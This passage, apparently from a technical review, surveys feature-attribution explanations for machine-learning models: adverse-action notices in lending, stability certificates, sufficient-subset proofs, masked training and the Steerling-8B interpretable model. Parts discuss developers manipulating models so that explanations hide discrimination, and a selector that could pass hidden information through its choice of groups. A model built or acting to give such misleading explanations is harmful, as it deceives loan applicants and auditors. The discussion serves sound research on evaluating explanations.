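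In 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance confirming that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms, but the duties did not change. In 2026 it removed the effects test, which concerns practices that disadvantage a protected group without treating its members differently on purpose. The notice requirement and the ban on deliberate discrimination remain. Congress intended the notices partly to discourage such discrimination, reasoning that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. That reasoning fails if a lender can refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and report an innocuous factor instead.

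Even a lender that follows the rules has considerable choice of benchmark. The official interpretation accepts, for example, either the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score or the average among all applicants. The table above uses these two reference groups, and the main reason for refusal is time in the job with one and income with the other.

The Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank later sought a patent, also combines related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history, before ranking them. This choice can change the ranking. Suppose three measures of credit history independently contribute 2, 2 and 1.5 points to a refusal, and income contributes 3. Income comes first if the features are ranked separately, but credit history comes first if its three measures are combined, because together they contribute 5.5 points.

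Grouping is sensible, since few applicants would want three versions of the same reason, and nothing suggests that the bank designed the procedure to conceal anything. Publishing a fixed procedure also makes it harder for a lender to choose a convenient reason for each applicant. Using a reference close to the approval threshold, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, would remove one more choice. But lenders would still decide how to group features and how to treat those that act together, and either decision can change which reasons appear in the notice.

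### Does this matter if the developer is honest?

An honest developer might object that nobody builds a deceptive model by accident. Bordt and colleagues largely accept this, since they consider post-hoc explanations useful for debugging and scientific discovery. A method can also resist manipulation and still be inaccurate on ordinary models. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline resisted manipulation best in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, but it did poorly in the planted-token tests on BERT. A developer choosing a method therefore learns more from tests with known answers than from attacks.

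Highlights remain ambiguous even when the developer is honest. The developer still has to choose a method and a reference group, and ordinary training can produce models that make similar predictions but get different explanations. A developer who settles disagreements between methods by using a favourite, as some did in the survey by Krishna and colleagues, is also selecting an explanation, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

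The objection is weakest from the recipient's point of view, because a loan applicant cannot tell which lenders are honest. Suppose 10% of lenders rely on a protected characteristic, and honest lenders always give harmless-looking explanations. If the discriminating lenders gave such explanations only 20% of the time, seeing one would reduce the chance that a lender discriminates from 10% to about 2%. If manipulation lets them give such explanations 95% of the time, the chance falls only to 9.5%. Manipulation therefore also harms honest lenders, because their accurate explanations no longer do much to show that they don't discriminate.

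## Methods built to answer the criticisms

Some proposed methods add a guarantee to the highlights of an existing model. Others retrain or replace the model, so the new highlights explain the new model and don't help someone disputing a decision the old one already made.

### Certificates of stability

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) defines a highlight as stable if the model's prediction from the highlighted parts alone stays the same no matter which other parts are restored. The paper illustrates instability with a vision model that recognises a goldfish from the quarter of a photograph that SHAP scored highest, but changes its answer to "axolotl" when one more patch is restored.

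This kind of certificate holds the highlight fixed and concerns whether the prediction changes, unlike the synonym-swap tests, which check whether the highlight changes. It therefore does not rule out a completely different highlight after a harmless edit.

Checking every combination of unmarked words is impractical, so Xue and colleagues certify a radius r, the number of words that anyone can add without changing the prediction. To get one, they replace the original model h with a smoothed model f. It averages h's outputs over random copies of the text, each of which keeps every word with probability λ:

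$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_s\,h(x\odot s),\qquad \Pr[s_i=1]=\lambda$$

An added word can affect only the copies that keep it, so it changes the probability of any label by at most λ. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two highest label probabilities when the smoothed model sees only the highlight. Each added word narrows the gap between them by at most 2λ, which gives

$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = ¼, r is 1.6, so adding any one word does not change the prediction. The gap between the probabilities cannot exceed 1, so with λ = ¼ the guarantee never covers more than two words. A similar formula, starting from the full text, gives the number of unmarked words that can be removed without changing the prediction.

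Larger radii require a smaller λ. Covering every combination in a 100-word review with 20 marked words would require both radii to reach 40, and therefore a λ of at most 1/80. The average copy would then contain little more than one word.

Smoothing can reduce accuracy, as the toy model shows. With λ = ½, the four possible copies of "not bad" are equally likely, and their scores of 0, 0, −1 and 0.5 average −0.125, so the smoothed model classifies the phrase as negative. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that smoothing multiplies the contribution of a combination of j words by $\lambda^j$, so it weakens combinations such as "not bad" more than single words.

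Xue and colleagues described the loss of accuracy as small. The later paper, which shares two of their three authors, calls the trade-off severe and reports a significant loss at λ = ¼, the value used in many of the earlier experiments. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed model, not the original.

### Estimating stability by sampling

Jin and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving the model unchanged and estimating how often its prediction survives. Their algorithm has four steps:

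1. Run the model on the highlight alone and record the label.
2. Pick at random from all the ways of adding up to r unmarked words.
3. Run the model on the result and check whether the label is the same.
4. Repeat this N times and report the share of runs that kept the label, called the stability rate.

For the estimate to be within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ, it is enough that

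$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε and δ both at 0.1, this is 2.996/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 runs are enough. Halving the error ε to 0.05 takes 600 runs. The number of runs does not depend on the length of the text or the size of the model.

If every sampled addition keeps the label, a related claim needs fewer runs. After 22 such runs, one can say with 90% confidence that at most 10% of the possible additions would change the prediction. The paper presents this as a way to certify the stricter guarantee of Xue and colleagues, but this claim is weaker because that 10% may include the word that matters most. Suppose a 40-word text has 10 marked words, and adding the unmarked word "not" would reverse the prediction. With r = 1 there are 31 options, including adding nothing, and 22 random picks miss "not" about 49% of the time.

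The team tested five ways of choosing highlights, one of them random, on 2,000 photographs and 10,653 tweets. Each highlight marked the top quarter of the input. For image models, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method did better than random highlighting. For RoBERTa on tweets, the methods differed less, so a high rate for text may reflect the classifier more than the highlight. Mild smoothing, with λ at 0.5 or above, generally raised the rates while reducing accuracy only slightly.

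The sampling method works on any model one can run, so it is a post-hoc repair. But a stable highlight may not be faithful. Program A, which stops searching when it finds "superb", still outputs "positive" when given only "delightful", and adding words never changes that output. "Delightful" therefore has a stability rate of 100% at every radius, although the program never searched for it in the original review. A classifier that labels every text positive would make all highlights perfectly stable.

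The rate also compares each result with the model's output on the highlight rather than on the full text. A highlight that leads to the wrong label can therefore score well unless someone also checks that it reproduces the original prediction.

### Provably sufficient subsets

A stricter guarantee covers changes to the unmarked inputs as well as their absence. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a set S of inputs as sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the others within a set distance ε of the original input x:

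$$\text{label}(x')=\text{label}(x)\quad\text{whenever } x'_S=x_S \text{ and } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

A program called a verifier tries to prove this for a given S. One way to shorten the explanation is to start with every input fixed and release them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the prediction still cannot change, the input stays free; otherwise it goes back into S. For n inputs this takes n proof attempts, and each can be slow for a large network.

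The result is subset-minimal, meaning that every input left in it is needed, but a shorter explanation may exist. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" if a review contains "superb", or both "solid" and "charming", and one review contains all three. A search that drops "superb" from the explanation first ends with "solid" and "charming". Neither of those words can then be dropped, even though "superb" alone would have been enough.

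Finding the smallest set is much harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) classifies the problem as $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for general neural networks. Such problems involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here, the choice is a set of inputs and the responses are changes to the other inputs. Computer scientists do not expect a fast general solution, even if a fast verifier were available.

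Neural additive models compute a separate score for each feature and add the scores up, which makes it much simpler to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction when their values are fixed. Suppose a prediction has a margin of 5 points, and changing each of its four features could lower the score by at most 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Fixing only the first feature leaves a possible loss of 6, which could overturn the prediction. Fixing the first two leaves a possible loss of 3, so two features are enough. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) develops explanations for this type of model. However, a model that only adds up word scores cannot represent how "not" changes the meaning of "bad" in "not bad", and a developer has to choose an additive model before training.

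The distance ε is also hard to choose for text. If ε is small, the guarantee around a word's embedding may cover no other real word. If the prediction is the same everywhere in that region, the empty set is already sufficient. A larger ε makes the guarantee more meaningful but may require nearly every word to be fixed.

A looser version replaces the proof with a probability. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) states it as

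$$\Pr_{z}\bigl[\text{label}(z)=\text{label}(x)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr]\ge\delta$$

where z is a random input that agrees with x on S, and δ is now the required probability of the same label. An anchor's precision measures the same kind of thing. For text, someone has to decide which words may fill the gaps, and different choices can make the same highlight pass or fail.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) argue that fast post-hoc searches find poor subsets of input features and rely on out-of-distribution inputs. They train a model to output a short sufficient subset along with each prediction. They report concise, faithful subsets with much less computation than post-hoc methods and comparable predictive performance. Their method avoids the post-hoc search, but only for models trained this way.

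Like Sullivan's elimination rule, a proof of sufficiency does not show which words the model used. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example in which "amazing" occurs twice. Either occurrence is a minimal sufficient subset, but the second does not reflect how the model reached its decision. A proof that certain facts guaranteed a refusal could still be valuable to a loan applicant, because it is a definite claim that an auditor can check.

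### Training a model on masked text

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because most models never learned to process partial inputs. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) propose training models so that these tests become meaningful. They start from the broader complaint that neither post-hoc nor built-in explanation has produced many successes.

One criticism of post-hoc research is that it keeps alternating between new methods and papers that debunk them, and that without guarantees, nobody could recognise a consistently faithful method if one appeared. But built-in explanations often cover only part of the model. A neural modular network, for example, answers a question through readable steps such as "find" and "filter", but each step is an opaque network that may not do what its name suggests. Many companies also lack the expertise to build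 models with built-in explanations, so they use off-the-shelf models.

The length of the gradient did very well in the planted-token tests on BERT but much less well on an LSTM. The complaint is therefore fair if it is about guarantees that hold across models, but too strong if it means that no post-hoc method has worked anywhere.

Madsen and colleagues propose an alternative, the faithfulness-measurable model. During training, the developer masks random parts of the examples so the model learns to predict from whatever remains. The architecture stays the same, and Madsen and colleagues cite versions based on RoBERTa and GPT-2. Measuring the effect of removing a few words then takes one more run of the model, on the kind of input it was trained on. A program can also search directly for the highlight with the best faithfulness score, instead of relying on a formula such as Integrated Gradients.

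Training on masked questions should remove some strange results, such as an ordinary model's confident answer about Tesla when given only the word "did". A model trained this way would have been trained on "did" alongside many different answers, so it should give less confident answers.

The training leaves other problems unsolved. When two words such as "superb" and "delightful" support the same verdict, masking either one alone still has little effect. It is also unclear whether to use comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which can rank highlights differently. The number of possible highlights grows exponentially with the length of the text, and the paper acknowledges that efficient searches are hard to design.

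Adding masked examples is a modest change for a developer who is about to train a classifier. A bank that already uses one would have to train it further, and the highlights would then explain the updated classifier, not the one used for past decisions. A model's owner could also still train it to respond misleadingly to fragments. Madsen and colleagues themselves warn against taking new approaches on trust, and recommend starting from a measurable definition of faithfulness that applies to every method of the same kind.

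### Scoring groups of words

Scores for groups of words can describe combinations that separate word scores cannot. If "bad" gets −1 and the group "not bad" gets 1.5, adding up the scores of the groups present in a text gives the right score for all four inputs of the toy model. You et al. prove more generally that if a function is a sum of m products of features, at most m groups are enough to predict the effect of every insertion and deletion exactly.

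The difficulty is finding the right groups among so many possible ones. Their system, Sum-of-Parts, learns to choose them. One attention module reads the input and proposes up to 20 groups, each containing the 20% of words or image patches that it scores highest. The original model, which stays frozen, makes a separate prediction from each group. Another attention module then weights these predictions, giving most groups a weight of zero so that a person has only a few to examine:

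$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\,h(g_i\odot x)$$

Here h is the original model, $g_i$ marks the members of group i, and $c_i$ is the group's weight. Training needs only the correct labels, not examples of good groups.

For comparison, the team also gave the original model only the top 20% of the input, as ranked by ordinary highlighting methods. With LIME's highlights, the error of an image classifier rose from 9.7% to 32.7%, and that of a BERT model that answers questions about passages rose from 31.8% to 47.5%. These figures show how much a single short highlight can leave out. The team also compared Sum-of-Parts with other models whose predictions are weighted sums over parts of the input, and Sum-of-Parts was the most accurate.

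The method's explanation is exact for the new weighted sum, but the original model never computed that sum when it processed the full input. The sum and the original model can therefore give different predictions, and a faithful explanation of the sum may not be faithful to the original model. The frozen model also has to make predictions from fragments of the input, which it may never have learned to handle.

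The module that chooses the groups receives the whole input, so it could encode the answer in its choice, as the selector in a select-then-predict model can. You et al. try to limit this by making group membership all-or-nothing, which removes one way of passing hidden information. The explanation still doesn't show why the module chose those groups.

### An interpretable language model at scale

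Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, takes the idea of training for explanation much further. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the intervention is of a kind that the model encountered in training.

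Agreement requires $|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$, where $\Delta$ is the observed change in the model's output, $\hat\Delta$ is the change the scores predict, and $\xi$ is a chosen tolerance. According to the paper, gradients fail this condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. Occlusion and SHAP with arbitrary replacement values fail the validity condition.

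Steerling is a diffusion language model that learns by filling in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens that start fully masked. The model has therefore been trained on masks as stand-ins for missing words. The team also masked users' messages during instruction training, so that the model would be used to masked words in prompts too.

The model has a second source of explanations, a layer that breaks each output score into contributions from concepts. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and the model learned about three times as many unlabelled ones. After instruction training, concepts accounted for 89% of the total size of the contributions. But each score can include contributions from up to 32 labelled concepts and 128 unlabelled ones, so a person cannot readily understand the full 89%.

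Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens before instruction training. The main run took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. The table compares its average benchmark scores with those of ordinary models of similar size:

| Model | Before instruction training (7 tests) | After instruction training (5 of the same tests or variants, plus others: 6 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
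| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling scores about 11% below the average for the other six models. After instruction training, it scores 26% below the average for the other five. The comparison models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so interpretability may not account for the whole gap. The comparison models are also well behind today's leading models.

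A better test of how the concept layer affects performance comes from smaller models that the team trained on the same data, with and without the layer. The layer slightly changed how fast performance improved with more computation, and the team found no performance loss that grew with scale. One reason is that the layer's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling.

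Training on heavily masked text lowered Steerling's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The score fell by roughly a quarter from its peak as the share of masked tokens rose towards 80%. In short follow-up runs, the score was 28.0% with heavy masking and 41.6% when the share varied evenly between low and high. A model can therefore learn to handle missing words without losing this much performance, provided the masking is not too heavy.

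Steerling's input highlights are supported by less evidence than its concepts. All four of the paper's interpretability measures concern concepts, and none tests whether the highlighted words are the ones that mattered. The paper defines a word's attribution as the change in output when a mask replaces the word. Attributions computed this way would automatically satisfy agreement for single words, but Steerling computes its highlights with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. In the toy model, with an input containing no words as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives "not" an attribution only half as large as the effect of removing it.

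Validity is also incomplete. Integrated Gradients moves each embedding gradually from the mask to the actual word, but training uses only whole masks and whole words. Only the ends of this path are therefore states that the model trained on, although the paper describes the whole path that way. The mask is still probably a better baseline than zeros, because it generally made Integrated Gradients more precise in the planted-token tests on BERT, which was also trained to fill in masks.

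A user of Steerling could avoid the unfamiliar path by using occlusion with the mask, which requires one run per word. Occlusion also works on ordinary language models, but they have no familiar replacement for the missing word.
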